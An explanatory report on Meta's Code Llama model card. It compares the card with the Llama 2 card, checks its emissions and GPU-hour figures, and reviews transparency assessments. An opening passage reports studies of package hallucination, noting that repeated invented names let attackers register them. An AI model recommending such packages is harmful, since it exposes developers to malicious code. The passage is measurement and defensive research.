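Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens. They generated 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models prompts based on real programming questions and on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands in the output, asked each model which packages the task needed, and compared all the names with the registries' January 2024 lists. The table shows the share of names that didn't exist.

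| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| Code Llama - Python 34B | 21.0% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Code Llama 7B invented packages at the highest rate of all the models in both languages. The 34B base model roughly matched GPT-3.5 on HumanEval but invented Python packages almost four times as often. HumanEval could not have measured this because its problems are small, self-contained functions.

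The figures may be somewhat too high for the models as Meta released them. Spracklen and colleagues ran compressed versions, and their copy of the 7B model solved only 19.6% of HumanEval, compared with 33.5% in Meta's test of the base model. Most of the names also came from questions about packages, though Code Llama 7B still invented 16% of the names in the Python install commands it wrote unprompted.

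The errors repeat often enough for an attacker to exploit. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times, using four models that included Code Llama 7B. In 43% of cases, the same name came back all ten times. Code Llama was also poor at detecting its own mistakes, because it classified most names as valid. Having it check its own answers lowered its rate of invented names only from 26.3% to 25.5%, while adding information about real packages to the prompt lowered the rate to 13.4%.

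The leading models of 2026 invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and found that they invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package names. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, invented 4.8%, so open models no longer have to be worse. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from the code and install commands and didn't question the models about packages.

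All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations seem uncommon so far, as Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave five newer models prompts that had earlier led to vulnerable code. Their answers mentioned 403 different Python modules (units of code that a program imports), 47 of which didn't exist. These figures count each module once, so they aren't comparable with the rates above, which count every mention.

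Small models still recommend nonexistent packages about as often as Code Llama did. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On average, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist, and the figure was 63.1% for one of the smallest models when it wrote Rust.

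## How does the card compare with Meta's Llama 2 card?

Meta modelled the Code Llama card on the one it had published with Llama 2 five weeks earlier. It published the Llama 2 card in two versions, a one-page version in the appendix of the Llama 2 paper and a longer one on the models' Hugging Face pages. In the table, "HF" marks what appears only in the longer version.

| Entry | Llama 2 card | Code Llama card |
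|---|---|---|
| Variations | 7B, 13B and 70B, pretrained and fine-tuned | 7B, 13B and 34B, in three variants |
| Input and output | Text only | Text only |
| Architecture | Transformer; names the fine-tuning methods | Transformer; covers infilling and context length |
| Training dates | January to July 2023 | January to July 2023 |
| Status | Static; better tuned versions to come | Static; better Instruct versions to come |
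| Intended use | Commercial and research use in English | The same, plus "relevant programming languages" |
| Out-of-scope uses | Three exclusions | The same three |
| Computing cluster | Research Super Cluster, production clusters and outside cloud services | Research Super Cluster |
| Computation | 3.3 million GPU hours; figures per model (HF) | 400,000 GPU hours |
| Emissions | 539 tonnes; figures per model (HF) | 65.3 tonnes |
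| Training data | 2 trillion tokens from public sources, over a million new human-annotated examples, no Meta user data | "The same data as Llama 2", plus unspecified data for Instruct |
| Data cutoff | September 2022; up to July 2023 for some tuning data | No entry |
| Evaluation results | Reference to the paper; benchmark and safety tables (HF) | Reference to the paper |
| Limitations | One paragraph; mentions bias (HF) | Nearly the same paragraph, without bias |

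### Which version Meta copied

On Hugging Face, Meta warns that Llama 2 may produce "inaccurate, biased or other objectionable responses". The Code Llama card says only "inaccurate or objectionable", but so does the card in the Llama 2 paper, so Meta may not have removed a warning about bias for Code Llama.

A typing error suggests that Meta worked from the paper's version. Both printed cards refer readers to a guide "available available at" a web address, while the Hugging Face card has the word only once. So Meta probably didn't delete the warning or the tables of results. The missing warning is still a gap, because Meta AI acknowledges in the Code Llama paper that language models can reproduce and even amplify biases in their training data.

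The identical training dates may be another leftover. Meta trained each Code Llama model from a finished Llama 2 model, so a January start is surprisingly early. It is possible, though, because Llama 2 7B would have taken about four days to train on 2,000 processors, a cluster size that Touvron and colleagues mention.

### What the Llama 2 card has and this one lacks

The short Llama 2 card gives a token count, a cutoff date and a statement that the training data contains no Meta user data. The Code Llama card has none of these. The Code Llama paper gives the token counts, but no cutoff date or statement about Meta user data.

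If Meta took all the code from the pool it had collected for Llama 2, the September 2022 cutoff would also apply to Code Llama. This is an inference, because Meta gives no date for the code it added.

The statement about user data was also worth repeating in the Code Llama card. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which covers Llama 4, Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant among its training data. Code Llama probably wasn't trained on such data, since Meta describes the code it used as publicly available, but the card doesn't rule it out.

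The longer Llama 2 card also shows that test results take up little space. One column gives each model's average pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP, which is 37.5% for Llama 2 70B. Based on the scores in the Code Llama paper, the 7B Code Llama base model has almost exactly the same average with a tenth of the parameters, and the 34B base model averages 51.9%. Developers could have seen this in the Code Llama card if Meta had added one column.

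### Emissions

A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The calculations below appear in neither card, but they use only Meta's figures. Dividing emissions by hours gives the same rate for both families:

$$\frac{65{,}300\text{ kg}}{400{,}000\text{ h}} \approx \frac{539{,}000\text{ kg}}{3{,}311{,}616\text{ h}} \approx 0.163\text{ kg per hour}$$

The two cards' emissions per processor-hour match more closely than they should. For Llama 2, Meta estimated emissions from the processors' maximum power, and the per-model figures imply about 0.423 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The limit per processor was 400 watts on the Research Super Cluster, or 0.169 kg per hour, and 350 watts on the production clusters, or 0.148 kg. Meta used both for Llama 2, which gives an average of 0.163 kg.

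The Code Llama card names only the Research Super Cluster, so 400,000 hours should have produced 67.8 tonnes. Meta may have scaled down the rounded totals on the Llama 2 card instead:

$$539 \times \frac{0.4\text{ million}}{3.3\text{ million}} \approx 65.3\text{ tonnes}$$

That is exactly the figure on the Code Llama card. If Meta did calculate it this way, the emissions entry adds no information beyond the number of hours. Like the Llama 2 card, the Code Llama card also gives a power range of 350 to 400 watts, so some of the training may have run on production clusters that the card does not mention.

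Touvron and colleagues warn that their estimate excludes cooling, networking, non-GPU server components and hardware manufacturing. Code Llama's figure presumably has the same gaps. It also can't include the pretraining of the three Llama 2 models that Code Llama is built on, which took about 1.6 million GPU hours and emitted 248 tonnes, almost four times Code Llama's total. Meta says it offset all emissions from both families.

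### Do 400,000 hours cover all nine models?

Llama 2 7B took 184,320 GPU hours for 2 trillion tokens, so 500 billion tokens should take a quarter of that, or 46,080 hours. The same calculation gives 92,160 hours for the 13B model and 259,584 for the 34B model. The three runs together would take 397,824 hours, leaving about 2,000 of the card's 400,000 hours for everything else.

Everything else was substantial. The table applies Llama 2's rates to each stage described in the paper, in thousands of GPU hours.

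| Stage | 7B | 13B | 34B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code training (500B tokens) | 46 | 92 | 260 | 398 |
| Second code training, without infilling | 46 | 92 | none | 138 |
| Extra Python training (100B tokens) | 9 | 18 | 52 | 80 |
| Long-context stage, base and Python | 2 | 7 | 11 | 21 |
| Instruct fine-tuning (about 5B tokens) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All stages | 104 | 211 | 326 | 641 |

The second row is there because the two smaller Python models, unlike the base models of the same size, had no infilling training and so seem to have needed a separate code training run. Without that row, the total is still about 503,000 hours. The figure in the long-context row is probably too low, since long sequences need more computation per token.

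There are several possible explanations:

- **Meta counted only the main code training.** The three runs come very close to 400,000 hours, and the Llama 2 card counts only pretraining. But the Code Llama card gives the figure as the total for "training all 9" models.
- **Training was faster than for Llama 2.** To fit every stage into 400,000 hours, each processor would have had to handle about 60% more tokens per hour. There was some room for improvement, as Llama 2 34B used 24% more hours per parameter than the 70B model. Bringing the 34B model up to the 70B's efficiency would cut the total to about 577,000 hours.
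- **Meta rounded heavily.** If 400,000 is correct only to the nearest hundred thousand, the true figure could be as high as 450,000. That would cover the long-context stage and the Instruct fine-tuning, but not the Python training as well.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Meta published GPU hours for each Llama 2 model but only a total for Code Llama, so readers can't tell which ones are.

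### The missing 34B model

The Hugging Face card for Llama 2 lists GPU hours for the 7B, 13B and 70B models that add up to 2,273,280, but it gives a total of 3,311,616. The difference of 1,038,336 hours, almost a third of the total, is the figure Touvron and colleagues list for the 34B model in their paper. Meta removed that model's row from the card's table but left its hours and emissions in the totals.

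Meta held back Llama 2 34B for lack of red teaming, then used it as the starting point for Code Llama 34B. Llama 2 34B is not in the Llama 2 card, and the Code Llama card does not include the origin of Code Llama 34B.

Code Llama 34B had been through the code training, so it was not the same model Meta had held back. Meta AI also did new red teaming, with some of the people who had tested Llama 2 Chat. The Code Llama paper includes automatic safety scores for the withheld models, and these show no sign of a special problem. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 Chat 34B scored 67.2%, compared with 64.1% for the released 70B chat model, and both produced almost no toxic text.

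Automatic benchmarks can't replace red teaming, which looks for failures that no one has yet written a test for. Meta AI presents the new red teaming as part of its safety analysis of Instruct, but it also released the 34B base and Python models, which had no safety tuning. Meta had released the other Llama 2 base models without safety tuning too, so this was its usual practice. But a developer choosing a 34B model would have wanted to know about the earlier delay, which the card could have mentioned in one sentence.

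### How outside assessors rated the documentation

The European Open Source AI Index, a project supported by the Dutch Research Council, assesses how open AI models are, criterion by criterion. Its Code Llama entry covers the 70B Instruct model of 2024. The assessors found that the code repository contains no training code, that the paper describes the hardware only "in aggregate and with a low level of detail", and that there is no datasheet (a document on how a dataset was made and what it contains). They also noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has not approved the licence.

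Most of this also applies to the nine models of August 2023, since they share the repository, the paper and the licence, but the assessment of the model card does not. According to the index, the card has some information on training but "mostly contains usage instructions". That describes the 70B model's Hugging Face page, which the assessors link to. The August 2023 card has almost no instructions.

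Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. It has never covered Code Llama, but the first edition, in October 2023, covered Llama 2. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Llama 2 ranked first of ten models, though even the best scores were low, ranging from 47 to 54.

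Meta has since lost that position. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the index's third edition, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31, the lowest of the six companies scored every year. One reason was that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Stricter scoring may also explain part of the drop. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The average score also fell, by 17 points compared with Meta's 29.

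The 2025 rules also suggest how Code Llama's hardware section would score today. Meta got a point for Llama 4's carbon emissions but none for computation, because it reported GPU hours and the index now requires the number of arithmetic operations. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, so the Code Llama card's emissions figure, even if flawed, is more than most of these companies published two years later.
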